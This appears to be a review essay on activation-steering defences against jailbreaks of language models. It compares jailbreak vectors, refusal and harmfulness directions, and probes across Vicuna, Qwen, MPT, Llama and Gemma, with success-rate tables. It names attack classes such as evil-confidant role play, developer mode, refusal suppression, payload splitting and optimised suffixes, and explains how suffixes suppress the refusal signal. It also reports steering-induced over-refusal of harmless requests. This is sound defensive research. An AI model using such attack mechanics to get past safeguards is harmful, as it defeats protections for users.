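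An early mistake almost kept optimised suffixes out of the comparison on Vicuna 13B. Ball and Panickssery (2024) summarised their work in a LessWrong post, *Jailbreak steering generalization*. A reader, Jannes Elstner, asked why the suffixes succeeded only about 3% of the time on that model, when the paper that introduced them had reported over 95%. He suspected a stricter definition of success, or that the model began to comply and then went back to refusing. Panickssery replied that they had reused existing suffixes without optimising them again for the model and the request. They then added suffixes optimised for each request, which succeed 86% of the time on Vicuna 13B in the final paper. A 3% success rate would have excluded the whole class on that model, and its vector turned out to be one of the best.

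### How similar are the jailbreak vectors?

Every pair of jailbreak vectors had a positive cosine similarity, and the mean for each of the four susceptible models was between 0.49 and 0.66. The vectors were most alike in the two larger models, Vicuna 13B and Qwen. These means imply that a direction averaged over these classes would have a mean cosine similarity of about 0.73 to 0.83 with the individual vectors, well above the level at which averaging would severely dilute each class.

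The similarity between jailbreak vectors could also be an artefact, because activations in language models tend to lie in a narrow cone, which makes all directions look somewhat alike. Ball and colleagues checked this with two other vectors. One contrasted harmful requests in English and Italian, a change that rarely jailbreaks most of the models, and the other contrasted happy and sad statements. The jailbreak vectors were markedly more similar to one another than to either of these, although the gap was smaller on MPT.

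That rules out the cone as the main explanation, but not a shared wrapper effect. Translating a request adds no text around it, so the Italian vector contains no wrapper. A better control would be one of the other 26 types, an inverted version of refusal suppression that has nearly the same length and layout as the ordinary version but invites the model to apologise. It succeeded on 5% of requests to Vicuna 13B, compared with 84% for the ordinary version. If its vector resembled the others as closely as the ordinary version's does, most of the similarity would come from the wrapper. The paper does not report this comparison.

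The classes also differ systematically. Ball and Panickssery plotted the activation differences for individual prompts along their principal components and found that the differences grouped by type of attack, such as personas, fictional settings and changes of style. Whether this matters for a defence depends on how well one class's vector works on another class.

### Each vector on its own class and on the others

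The table gives the average ASR after steering with each vector. Each average covers all the attack classes tested on that model, including the vector's own. The table leaves out four vectors that Ball and colleagues computed only for MPT. A dash means the attack worked too rarely on that model, or its apparent successes were not real answers.

| Attack class that supplied the vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
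|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style rules (short words, no punctuation) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Style rules (JSON format) | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Refusal suppression | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Role play as an evil confidant | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| Role play as an amoral adviser | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Pretended developer mode | 1.2% | 3.8% | 0.0% | – |
| Prescribed opening of the answer | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
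| Examples in JSON | 3.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| Poetry tasks | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Distracting tasks | 1.9% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Wikipedia article with title | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Payload splitting | 1.2% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Optimised suffix | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Random vector | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

Every jailbreak vector did far better than the random one. The weakest were the Wikipedia-title vector on both Vicuna models, the distractor vector on Vicuna 7B and the evil-confidant vector on MPT. An attack's success rate seems to be a poor predictor of how well its vector works. The evil-confidant attack succeeded on 84% of requests to Vicuna 13B and 65% to MPT, yet its vector stopped every attack on Vicuna 13B and was the worst on MPT.

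The paper's appendix gives the ASR for every pair of vector and class on these four models. The averages below, calculated from those figures, separate each vector's results on its own class from its results on the rest, so that class-specific directions can be compared with directions taken from other classes.

| Model | Vector's own class | Other classes | Weakest vector on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
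| Vicuna 13B | 0.0% | 2.7% | 14.2% (Wikipedia title) |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.8% | 2.8% | 15.0% (distractors) |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% (evil confidant) |
| MPT 7B | 0.4% | 4.7% | 11.5% (evil confidant) |

Across the four models, 3 of 1,040 attacks (0.3%) succeeded despite steering with their own class's vector, compared with 343 of 12,520 trials (2.7%) with another class's vector. A class's own vector is therefore safer on average than another class's, but the gap is small compared with the 57% to 71% of attacks that succeeded under a random vector. In 78% of the pairings between different classes, the other class's vector stopped all 20 attacks.

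Two vectors, for distractors and Wikipedia titles, accounted for 69% of the failures on Vicuna 7B. On MPT, attacks with short-word style rules were unusually hard to stop with vectors from other classes. Eleven of those thirteen vectors let some of the attacks succeed, and the average success rate across all thirteen was 19%. With the plain Wikipedia vector, 55% succeeded, the highest rate in any of the tables. The class's own vector stopped all 20 attacks. This is the experiment's best evidence that a mismatched correction can fail where a matched one works.

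However, a defender who had picked the right vector would have gained nothing from class-specific ones, because on each of the four models at least one vector stopped every attack in every class. On Vicuna 13B, both the optimised-suffix vector and the evil-confidant vector did this. Five vectors did so on Vicuna 7B, and ten of the twelve did on Qwen. On MPT only one did, and it came from an attack that presents the request as text the model itself abbreviated.

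However, picking the best vector after seeing the results overstates how well it works, and the samples are small. A vector that really left 14% of a class's attacks working would still stop all 20 about 5% of the time. The best vector on one model may also be a poor choice on another, as the evil-confidant vector was. The optimised-suffix vector was the most consistent, with a perfect result on all three models that had one.

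There is less evidence from Llama models because few of the attacks worked on them. Ball and colleagues added an attack that combines a hypothetical scenario, instructions not to refuse and an optimised suffix, which succeeded 78% to 95% of the time. They tested its vector along with those for distractors and, on one model, refusal suppression. On Llama 2 13B, no attack succeeded after steering with either vector. On Llama 3 8B, the combined attack's vector stopped every attack, while 5% still succeeded with the distractor vector.

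Transfer was less complete on Llama 3.2 3B, where the three vectors left between 9% and 18% of attacks working on average. The distractor vector's results varied widely across the three classes. Their mean was 17.8% and their standard deviation was 30.8, the largest possible for three percentages with that mean, so the vector must have left about 53% of one class working and none of the other two. The paper gives no pairwise results for the Llama models, so it is unclear whether that class was the one the vector was derived from.

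### How much of the success comes from a strong push?

If the steering is strong enough to stop nearly every attack, a poorly aimed vector can look as good as a well-aimed one. This concern applies most to Qwen, where transfer was almost perfect but subtracting jailbreak vectors also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by up to 16 percentage points. The drop was at most 5 points on the Llama models and 2.8 on the Vicuna models and MPT. The vectors may have been long relative to Qwen's activations, in which case its results are weak evidence of how well each vector was aimed.

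Results from other layers of Qwen support this suspicion somewhat. Steering left an average of 0.1% of attacks working at layer 20, the best layer, but 8% at layer 15 and 10% at layer 25. Differences between the attack classes' vectors, which were absent at layer 20, also appeared at these layers. At layer 25, the Wikipedia-title vector left 28% of attacks working, while the optimised-suffix vector left 0.4%. These extra runs used only the classifier to measure success, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with those from layer 20.

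The random control also shows that some attacks are easy to disrupt. On MPT, the random vector alone stopped 19 of the 20 attacks that use examples in JSON, so jailbreak vectors' success against this class is weak evidence that it has anything in common with the others. On Vicuna 13B, the random vector stopped all the distractor attacks only because the model produced just a line break. Ball and colleagues note that random vectors added noise and occasionally produced answers that no longer addressed the question, while most jailbreak vectors led to a direct refusal.

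A defence should produce direct refusals, but a vector that made the model refuse everything would also get a perfect score on this test. Apart from the exam, the paper reports no measurements on harmless requests under steering with jailbreak vectors, so it cannot show how much over-refusal each vector causes. A borrowed vector might need a higher steering strength than a class-specific one to reach the same ASR, and so make the model refuse more harmless requests. Testing all vectors at one fixed strength would not reveal this difference.

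Steering also made some answers worse. In one example from Vicuna 13B, steering with the vector for the amoral adviser produced a refusal that kept repeating that the activity was illegal. Ball and colleagues suggest that tuning the layer and the multiplier would reduce such damage, but leave that to later work.

### What remains when the harmfulness direction is removed?

Ball and colleagues propose that the jailbreaks share a mechanism, making the model perceive a request as less harmful. They measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the harmfulness direction at each token. For harmful requests without a jailbreak, the similarity rose sharply towards the end of the instruction. On Vicuna 13B, it ended up lower for every jailbreak class they plotted, and the other models showed similar patterns. The drop was largest on Vicuna 13B and much smaller on MPT.

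The size of the drop did not predict which attacks succeeded. Distractors and poetry tasks tended to cause the largest drops, but the poetry attack succeeded on only a third of requests to Vicuna 13B. On Qwen, the evil confidant attack caused a relatively small drop and succeeded 96% of the time. For attacks that succeed even though the model still represents the request as harmful, Ball and colleagues point to the two explanations in *Jailbroken*, mismatched generalisation and competing objectives.

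To find out how much of the transfer depends on harmfulness, they subtracted each jailbreak vector's projection onto the harmfulness direction and repeated the steering with the residual vectors. If all the useful overlap between classes lay along that direction, the residual vectors should do no better than a random vector. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the share of the jailbreak vectors' advantage over the random vector that was lost after the subtraction.

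| Model | ASR with jailbreak vectors | ASR with residual vectors | ASR with random vector | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% | 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% | 69% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% | 48% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% | 3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 18.8% | 85.3% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% | 49% |

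The residual figure for Llama 3 8B is the average of the two values in the appendix, 37.5% and 0%. The paper's main table gives 35.4% instead, with the same standard deviation as for Llama 3.2 3B, which looks like a copying error.

Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central mechanism but not the only one, partly because the attack success rate did not return to 100%. The rate under a random vector is a fairer benchmark than 100%, since random steering alone stops about a third of the attacks. By that standard, the harmfulness direction accounts for most of the transfer on the Vicuna models and Llama 2, about half on Qwen and Llama 3.2, and hardly any on MPT.

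Removing the direction made the jailbreak vectors only slightly less similar to one another. This may seem to conflict with the large loss of effect, but the geometry allows it. Suppose that two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.6 and that each has a cosine of −0.4 with the harmfulness direction. That direction contributes $0.4^2 = 0.16$ to their similarity. After its removal, the cosine is

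$$\frac{0.6 - 0.16}{1 - 0.16} \approx 0.52$$

So a direction can account for little of the overlap between vectors but most of their effect on refusal. On the Vicuna models, much of the overlap between the attack classes' vectors seems to contribute little to stopping attacks, as expected if it came from the wrapper.

The residual vectors also differed far more from class to class than the originals did. On Qwen, the residual vector for short-word style rules left 3% of attacks working, while the one for Wikipedia titles left 85%, which is worse than random. With the harmfulness direction included, all twelve Qwen vectors had been within a percentage point of one another. The harmfulness direction had apparently made up for large differences in how useful the rest of each vector was.

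MPT needs a different explanation. Removing the harmfulness direction changed its jailbreak vectors little because they did not point strongly away from that direction to begin with. Attacks on MPT may work in another way, or the estimated direction may be a poor one for that model. In the printed examples, adding this direction to a harmless question made the Vicuna models and Qwen refuse outright, whereas MPT declined to take a position and then answered. That is only one example per model, but Ball and colleagues also warn that one contrast between harmful and harmless prompts may not fully capture how harmfulness is represented.

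The harmfulness direction also reflects refusal, so what Ball and colleagues call harmfulness suppression may partly be suppression of refusal, which any successful jailbreak suppresses by definition.

### Does transfer show a common mechanism?

Ball and colleagues infer that different jailbreaks may exploit a common internal mechanism, because the vectors are similar and work against other attack classes, but they call the evidence preliminary. They also tested the reverse effect by adding jailbreak vectors to the activations for plain harmful requests. The four susceptible models then complied with 27% to 93% of the requests, depending on the vector, compared with at most 19% for a random vector. The vectors therefore capture something that weakens refusal, and their success as a defence is not due only to disrupting the prompt.

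But a correction can transfer between attack classes that don't share a mechanism. Suppose again that the loss of refusal is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, $w^{\top}h$. Subtracting class $j$'s vector lowers this sum by $w^{\top}v_j$, whatever attack is in the prompt. This stops an attack of class $k$ if the reduction is large enough to offset what that attack added. The two attacks could have raised the sum in different ways, for example one by exploiting a conflict between the model's aims and the other by exploiting a gap in its safety training.

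Ball and colleagues kept only attacks that work reasonably well, so most of the vectors were bound to oppose refusal to some degree. Successful transfer shows that the attacks converge at a common point late in the process, where one correction can act on them all. That is what matters for a defence, but the claim that jailbreaks succeed through a common mechanism needs more support.

If the weighted sum fully explained the results, some vectors would be stronger than others and some attacks harder to stop, but a vector that did better on one class would never do worse on another. The pairwise results mostly fit this prediction, with a few exceptions. On MPT, 3.9% of attacks overall still worked against the poetry vector, compared with 5.7% against the Wikipedia-title vector. But the poetry vector left 35% of the evil-confidant attacks working, while the Wikipedia-title vector stopped all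 of them. With 20 attacks per class and nearly 200 pairings on that model, chance could produce some reversals, though one this large suggests that the class remainders have some influence.

The choice of attacks limits the inference further. Ball and colleagues left out encodings such as Base64, multi-turn attacks and attacks that require a system prompt. They included simpler disguises, such as removing the vowels from a request, but these succeeded too rarely for the steering tests. Encodings are the standard example of mismatched generalisation, so most of the remaining attacks work by competing objectives. Ball and colleagues also note that attacks with very many examples in the prompt may work differently.

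Payload splitting is the main exception, and it offers a small test of whether one correction can work for both of the explanations in *Jailbroken*. On Vicuna 13B, 5% of split-payload attacks still worked under the amoral-adviser vector, and 10% of amoral-adviser attacks still worked under the payload-splitting vector. On Vicuna 7B, both figures were zero. Averaged over all the vectors derived from other attacks, 2.5% of split-payload attacks still worked on the 13B model and 5% on the 7B model, compared with 65% and 30% under the random vector. At least for these two models, much the same correction works against an attack that hides the words of a request and one that gives the model a persona.

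These results all come from fairly small models, the newest from 2024. The three models with stronger safety training provide data on only two or three attack classes each. An attack that succeeds against stronger safety training may have to change the activations in a more unusual way, and the uneven results on Llama 3.2 3B are consistent with that.

### What would a pooled direction have done?

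The pairwise results allow a rough prediction for the missing comparison. If the loss of refusal is a weighted sum and each class vector has length 1, subtracting a pooled direction rescaled to the same length lowers that sum by

$$\frac{w^{\top}s}{\lVert s\rVert} = \frac{1}{\lVert s\rVert}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w^{\top}v_k$$

The pooled direction's effect is the average effect of the class vectors divided by the length of their average. With the cosines that Ball and colleagues measured, that length is about 0.73 to 0.83, so the pooled direction would have 1.2 to 1.4 times the effect of an average class vector. It should do better than a vector borrowed at random from another class, and a few weak vectors like the one for Wikipedia titles wouldn't weaken it much. It might not match the best single vector, and it couldn't beat the class-specific vectors by much on these attacks, since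 those vectors let through only 0.3%.

The prediction fails if the shared component is large but mostly irrelevant to the behaviour. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes such a case in models that answer medical questions. On average, 88% of each failure type's vector aligned with a shared direction that separates incorrect from correct answers. Steering every input along this shared component lowered performance by 12.1 percentage points. Jailbreak vectors are more promising because each one already works across classes on its own. But the residual test suggests that much of their overlap also has little effect on refusal.

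The closest result from another setting comes from Wei, Li and colleagues, who studied models that take images. They computed jailbreak directions from three sets of harmful requests and found that the direction was consistent across the sets. This would favour pooling, but the consistency is across collections of requests, and a defence against text jailbreaks has to handle different attack techniques.

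## Why might one direction be enough?

The transfer that Ball and colleagues observed would make sense if refusal depended on a single signal late in the model's processing. Attacks could affect that signal through different mechanisms and change the activations in many other ways, but each would succeed only by weakening the signal. A defence that restored it would then stop them all, even if their jailbreak vectors had little in common.

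A threshold captures this bottleneck argument. Suppose that a model refuses whenever the projection of its activation $h$ onto a unit vector $r$ exceeds a value $t$. A plain harmful request has projection $s$, and an attack of class $k$ lowers it to $s - a_k$. Adding $\alpha r$ brings refusal back if

$$s - a_k + \alpha > t$$

Any change the attack makes at right angles to $r$ can be ignored. The attack classes then differ only in the steering strength they require, which fits the finding in *AdaSteer* that this strength grows with how far an attack has moved the activation away from refusal.

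Harmless requests get the same push. One with projection $b$ still receives an answer only if $b + \alpha < t$. Some value of $\alpha$ satisfies both conditions only if

$$s - a_k > b$$

so the attacked request must still have a larger projection than the harmless one. Say that the threshold is 5, a harmful request has projection 8 and a harmless one has projection 1. If a role-play attack lowers the 8 to 4, adding 2 restores refusal and leaves the harmless request at 3, well below the threshold. If a suffix lowers the 8 to 1, any push that takes the attacked request past 5 takes the harmless one past it too. One direction could therefore restore refusal under every attack and still be useless as a defence, because the model would refuse everything.

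### A signal that attacks suppress

The argument comes mainly from Arditi and colleagues, who found a refusal direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The direction controlled refusal, at least for requests without a jailbreak. Erasing it from the models' activations mostly stopped them from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse most of 100 harmless ones.

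Llama 2 was a partial exception. With the refusal direction erased, the 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 80% of test requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 23% with its default prompt, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the model was following this instruction as it would any other. If so, a model can decline a request without relying on the refusal direction.

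One experiment ran Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful requests in three versions: plain, with a suffix optimised to jailbreak the model, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activations at the last token stayed close to the refusal direction in the plain and random versions, but the optimised suffix greatly reduced this similarity. Eight attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens, contributed most to the refusal direction. Under the optimised suffix, these heads attended to the suffix instead of the request, and their contribution shrank.

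The suffix acts through the bottleneck, but it left the suppressed requests about as similar to the refusal direction as harmless requests were, which is the unfavourable case in the example above. If refusal depended on this projection alone, no multiplier could restore it under this suffix without also making the model refuse harmless requests.

The experiment covers one suffix on one small model, and Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as an existence proof, found by a method that is probably not optimal. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) adds some support. It cites a 2024 paper by Yu and others, which introduced the fine-tuning method ReFAT, as showing that adversarial attacks exploit the refusal direction. Neither result shows that every class of attack, including role play and payload splitting, exploits that direction.

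### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A defence could avoid the unfavourable case if the model still recognised an attacked request as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signs of this recognition in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the template tokens that follow it. Removing the template tokens reduced Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

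"LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately" compares a model's activations at two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the chat template that follows it. At each position, the paper computes one average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. It then checks which average is closer to the activations for requests the model handled wrongly, meaning harmful ones it answered and harmless ones it refused. At the last instruction token, these activations were closer to the average for requests of the same harmfulness, but at the last template token they were closer to the average for requests that received the same response. So the model seems to represent how harmful a request is before it represents whether to refuse.

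Steering experiments supported this reading. Adding either direction could make a model refuse, so refusal alone could not distinguish them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model would normally answer no. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while steering along the refusal direction left it at no. This difference is hard to explain if both directions represent the same thing.

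The distinction between recognising harm and refusing also resolves a disagreement that Arditi and colleagues noted. Zou and colleagues had found that optimised suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness, while Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction heavily suppressed. Both can be right if the suffix suppresses refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested suffixes, persuasion and jailbreak templates, and they report that certain methods do reduce the refusal signal without fully changing the model's representation of harmfulness.

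The refusal directions were more alike across risk categories than the harmfulness directions, so a single late correction should suit a wide range of subjects. If the model still represents a jailbroken request as harmful, a defence can use that signal to decide when to steer, adding the refusal direction only to requests represented as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal that roughly matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to flag unsafe content, across jailbreak methods.

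But the drops in harmfulness that Ball and colleagues measured suggest that some attacks may lower both signals. Their jailbreak vectors come from the last instruction token, where harmfulness seems to dominate, so the vectors may capture changes in what the model recognises as well as changes in its decision. If an attack made a request look harmless at both positions, a defence of this kind would have no signal to use.

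### More than one way to induce refusal

Later work disputes that there is only one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by training them instead of subtracting averages. They started with a random vector and adjusted it so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

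In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found several directions that met these goals. They also found whole regions, called concept cones, in which every direction does. A cone with $N$ dimensions consists of all the combinations

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the basis vectors $b_i$ are at right angles to one another and at least one $\lambda_i$ is positive. Two directions in the same cone can therefore be perpendicular and still both control refusal.

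Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues used a stricter test for independence: intervening on one direction must not affect the other as the activations pass through the model. They found several refusal directions that passed this test.

Adding any one of these directions can make a model refuse a harmless request, even though presumably none of its refusal mechanisms is active on such a request. A universal defence might therefore work even if different attacks suppress different mechanisms, because it could restore refusal through one mechanism after an attack has disabled another.

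If the corrections for all attack classes lie in one cone, their average, the pooled direction, lies in it too. This is because each correction combines the cone's basis vectors with non-negative coefficients, and averaging keeps those coefficients non-negative. The pooled direction should therefore also induce refusal, so useful corrections would not cancel each other out when averaged. However, Wollschläger and colleagues derived their cones from plain harmful and harmless requests, and it is an open question whether the corrections for real jailbreak classes share a cone.

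Some directions within a cone work better than others. On XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous and harmful ones for comparison, the model refused more harmful requests when steered with the trained directions than with the mean difference, at any given level of over-refusal. Removing a trained direction also lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by about 40% less, on average, than removing the mean difference did. The usual refusal direction is therefore one of many that work, and probably not the most selective.

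### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than danger. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes refusal directions for 11 categories. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. The other five cover requests beyond the model's abilities, requests that treat the model as human, two kinds of unclear request, and over-refusal. Each direction is the mean difference between 32 requests that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

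On Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the categories' directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Their average, calculated from the published table, is 0.55, about as high as for Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors. Directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95, so noise doesn't explain the differences between categories. The true differences may be even larger, because the harmless requests for ten of the categories came from the same pool.

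Joad and colleagues then steered three models with each direction and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They chose the requests so that, without steering, a model would refuse half of each group. The table lists the refusal rates on harmful and then harmless requests for six of the 11 directions.

| Direction computed from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
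| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| General safety requests | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 94% / 97% |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 96% / 100% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98% / 97% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 100% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

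All the directions made the models refuse except the one for incomplete requests, which was weak on Llama and did essentially nothing on Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions work like one control knob, since each gives nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

The table is better evidence that the directions all increase refusal than that they all make the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. At these strengths, the models refused almost every request, harmful or not. Across all 11 directions and three models, they handled between 47.5% and 53.5% of requests correctly, and a model that refuses every request would score 50%. Directions that differ in selectivity could therefore look the same in this table.

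Weaker steering would be more informative, but the published figures are hard to interpret. On Llama at a multiplier of 1, over-refusal was between 30% and 34% for all 11 directions, while refusal of harmful requests ranged from 46% with the direction for incomplete requests to 60% with the one for crime. That would be a real difference in selectivity, but the unsteered model starts at 44% and 26% in the same table, when the design called for 50% on both. On Gemma, even with the weakest steering, the model refuses about 95% of harmful requests and 24% of harmless ones, an implausible improvement if both rates started at 50%.

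Adding any of the directions could increase refusal, but removing them had unequal effects. On Gemma, removing a single category's direction changed at most 14% of refusals across a mixed set of harmful requests, whereas removing one computed from all 11 categories changed 81%. The other two models showed the same pattern less sharply. This is the closest thing here to a comparison between pooled and specific directions. Some of the gap may come from how the researchers computed the directions, since in another of their tests a single safety direction removed nearly all of Gemma's refusals in several safety categories. The result also concerns categories of refusal, all without jailbreaks, and a defence has to add refusal rather than remove it.

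### How different vectors can have the same effect

Suppose once more that refusal depends on a weighted sum, $w^{\top}h$, with $w$ of length 1. Two steering vectors can each lie at 60 degrees to $w$, so that half of each vector's length counts towards refusal. If the remaining parts are at right angles to each other, the cosine between the vectors is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0 = 0.25$$

which puts them about 75 degrees apart. They look quite different, yet equal multipliers give equal pushes towards refusal. Each needs twice the multiplier of a vector that points straight along $w$, and each moves the activation sideways by 1.7 times the useful push.

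The same model explains why the trade-off might not depend on the direction. Adding $\alpha d$ to every activation raises every request's score by the same amount,

$$\delta = \alpha\, w^{\top} d$$

The refusal rate is then the share of harmful requests that scored above $t - \delta$ before steering, and the over-refusal rate is the same share for harmless requests. Both depend on the vector only through $\delta$, so every vector with a positive effect gives the same curve of refusal against over-refusal as its multiplier grows. A better vector just reaches each point on that curve with a smaller multiplier. If the defence adds the vector equally to every input, no direction, pooled or class-specific, could be more selective than another.

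The better trade-off that Wollschläger and colleagues obtained on XSTest contradicts this, so the weighted sum can't be a complete explanation. Later layers probably respond to the sideways part of a vector differently for harmful and harmless requests. Siu and colleagues, who choose a direction by how closely the steered activations resemble those from requests the model naturally refuses or answers, also report making weakly aligned models safer with a minimal increase in false refusals. The gain from choosing a direction well in this way has to be measured, and it could differ between attack classes.

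Even if the sideways part hardly affects whether a model refuses, it may affect what the model says. Joad and colleagues found that when they steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as human, it refused harmful requests by citing its limitations. Most of the safety directions made it cite danger or ethics instead. The contrast was less clear in the other models.

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) measured this on Gemma 2 9B with a single direction and prompts the model already refuses. They trained one linear classifier to separate harmful requests from neutral ones, and another to separate questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt, from neutral ones. The two classifier directions were about 75 degrees apart. But they steered with mean differences, and the mean-difference direction for harmful requests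 had a cosine similarity of only 0.68 with its classifier direction.

Adding the mean-difference vector for harmful requests to ten prompts about the model changed the wording of the refusals. Terms about danger or illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of the same size gave rates between 1.1 and 2.2. The refusal rate started at 100% and stayed above 80%. Adding the vector for questions about the model to harmful requests raised phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.2 to only 2.8 per 100 tokens.

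Each result comes from only ten prompts, so the exact figures mean little, but the effect on wording was large and also appeared in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. This suggests that some differences between refusal directions don't matter for a defence, since a refusal protects equally well whether it mentions danger or the model's limitations. The differences between jailbreak vectors may still matter, because those vectors come from prompts with different wrappers, whereas Khindkar and Povarova studied different reasons for refusing.

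Steering can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In one experiment, raising the activity of 250 sparse autoencoder features linked to harmful requests made Gemma refuse 8 of 50 ordinary questions, in one case warning that learning Spanish is potentially dangerous. Raising random features caused no refusals in 150 trials.

### A fixed direction with a variable correction

JRS-Rem, a defence for vision-language models by Wei, Li and colleagues, corrects each input only by as much as the image has moved it along a jailbreak direction. The size of the correction therefore varies with the input even though the direction is fixed, so the argument about identical trade-offs doesn't apply.

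Its design relies on a version of the bottleneck argument. The models' activations for successful attacks differed from those for both refused requests and harmless ones. The main axis of variation separated harmful from harmless inputs, and the next separated refusal from compliance. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about legality or ethics. Wei, Li and colleagues infer that the models detected the harm but failed to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found something similar for certain text jailbreaks.

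To test whether the direction depends on the subject of the request, they computed one from each of five harm categories: animal harm, financial harm, privacy violations, self-harm and violence. They then tested each direction on the other four categories, using the model LLaVA-1.5-7B. The average attack success rate across those four was within 1.8 percentage points of the rate with the main direction, which they had computed from a sample of the same data set. For individual pairs of categories, the gap reached 3.5 points. Without a defence, 77% to 92% of attacks succeeded, depending on the category. Directions computed from two other data sets gave success rates within 1.7 points of the rate with the main direction. Removing an equally large component along a random direction had almost no effect.

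This is good evidence that a defence doesn't need separate directions for fraud and violence. But these comparisons vary the harm category and the data set, not the attack class. In all of them, the attacker added a related picture and a typed keyword to an openly harmful request.

In other experiments, they applied the main direction, unchanged, to five adversarial attacks that use different techniques: three that the paper classes as geometry-based, one that optimises the image and one that shuffles the text and image. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the ASR fell from 64–85% to 9–15%, and on two other models it fell to 12% or less for every attack. So one direction can work against several kinds of image attack that were not used to compute it. However, Wei, Li and colleagues did not compute directions from those attacks, and a matched direction might have stopped some of the remaining 9–15%. Their method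 also doesn't defend against text-only jailbreaks.

The direction did worst on LLaVA-1.5-7B when the text no longer stated the harmful aim and the model had to infer it from the image. On one such data set, the ASR fell from 67% to 35%, the highest remaining in any of that model's main tests. On the other two models, the ASR for the same data set fell to 9% and 4%. A correction that relies on the model recognising harm may be weaker when the attack makes the harm difficult to recognise, and that difficulty seems to vary by model.

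## Which attacks does a shared direction miss?

Ball and colleagues found that a correction computed from one attack class usually stops the others. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) comes close to the opposite conclusion, that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of the prompt and no simple direction covers them all. Both groups took attacks from *Jailbroken*, but Ball and colleagues steered their models, while Kirch and colleagues mainly trained probes to predict from the activations whether a jailbreak would succeed.

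### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on five chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes took the activation at the last token of the prompt as input. They included a linear probe, a small neural network (an MLP) with one hidden layer of eight units, and a small transformer. Half of the examples were successful jailbreaks, so guessing whether an attack had succeeded would be right 50% of the time.

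When the test prompts came from the same attack methods as the training prompts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on two Llama models and a Mistral model, and at least 70% of the time on Qwen and Gemma. In a harder test, the researchers left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out class was typically below 70% and often below random guessing. The non-linear probes transferred about as poorly as the linear one. All three kinds of probe transferred fairly well only on the Mistral model, which has no explicit safety fine-tuning.

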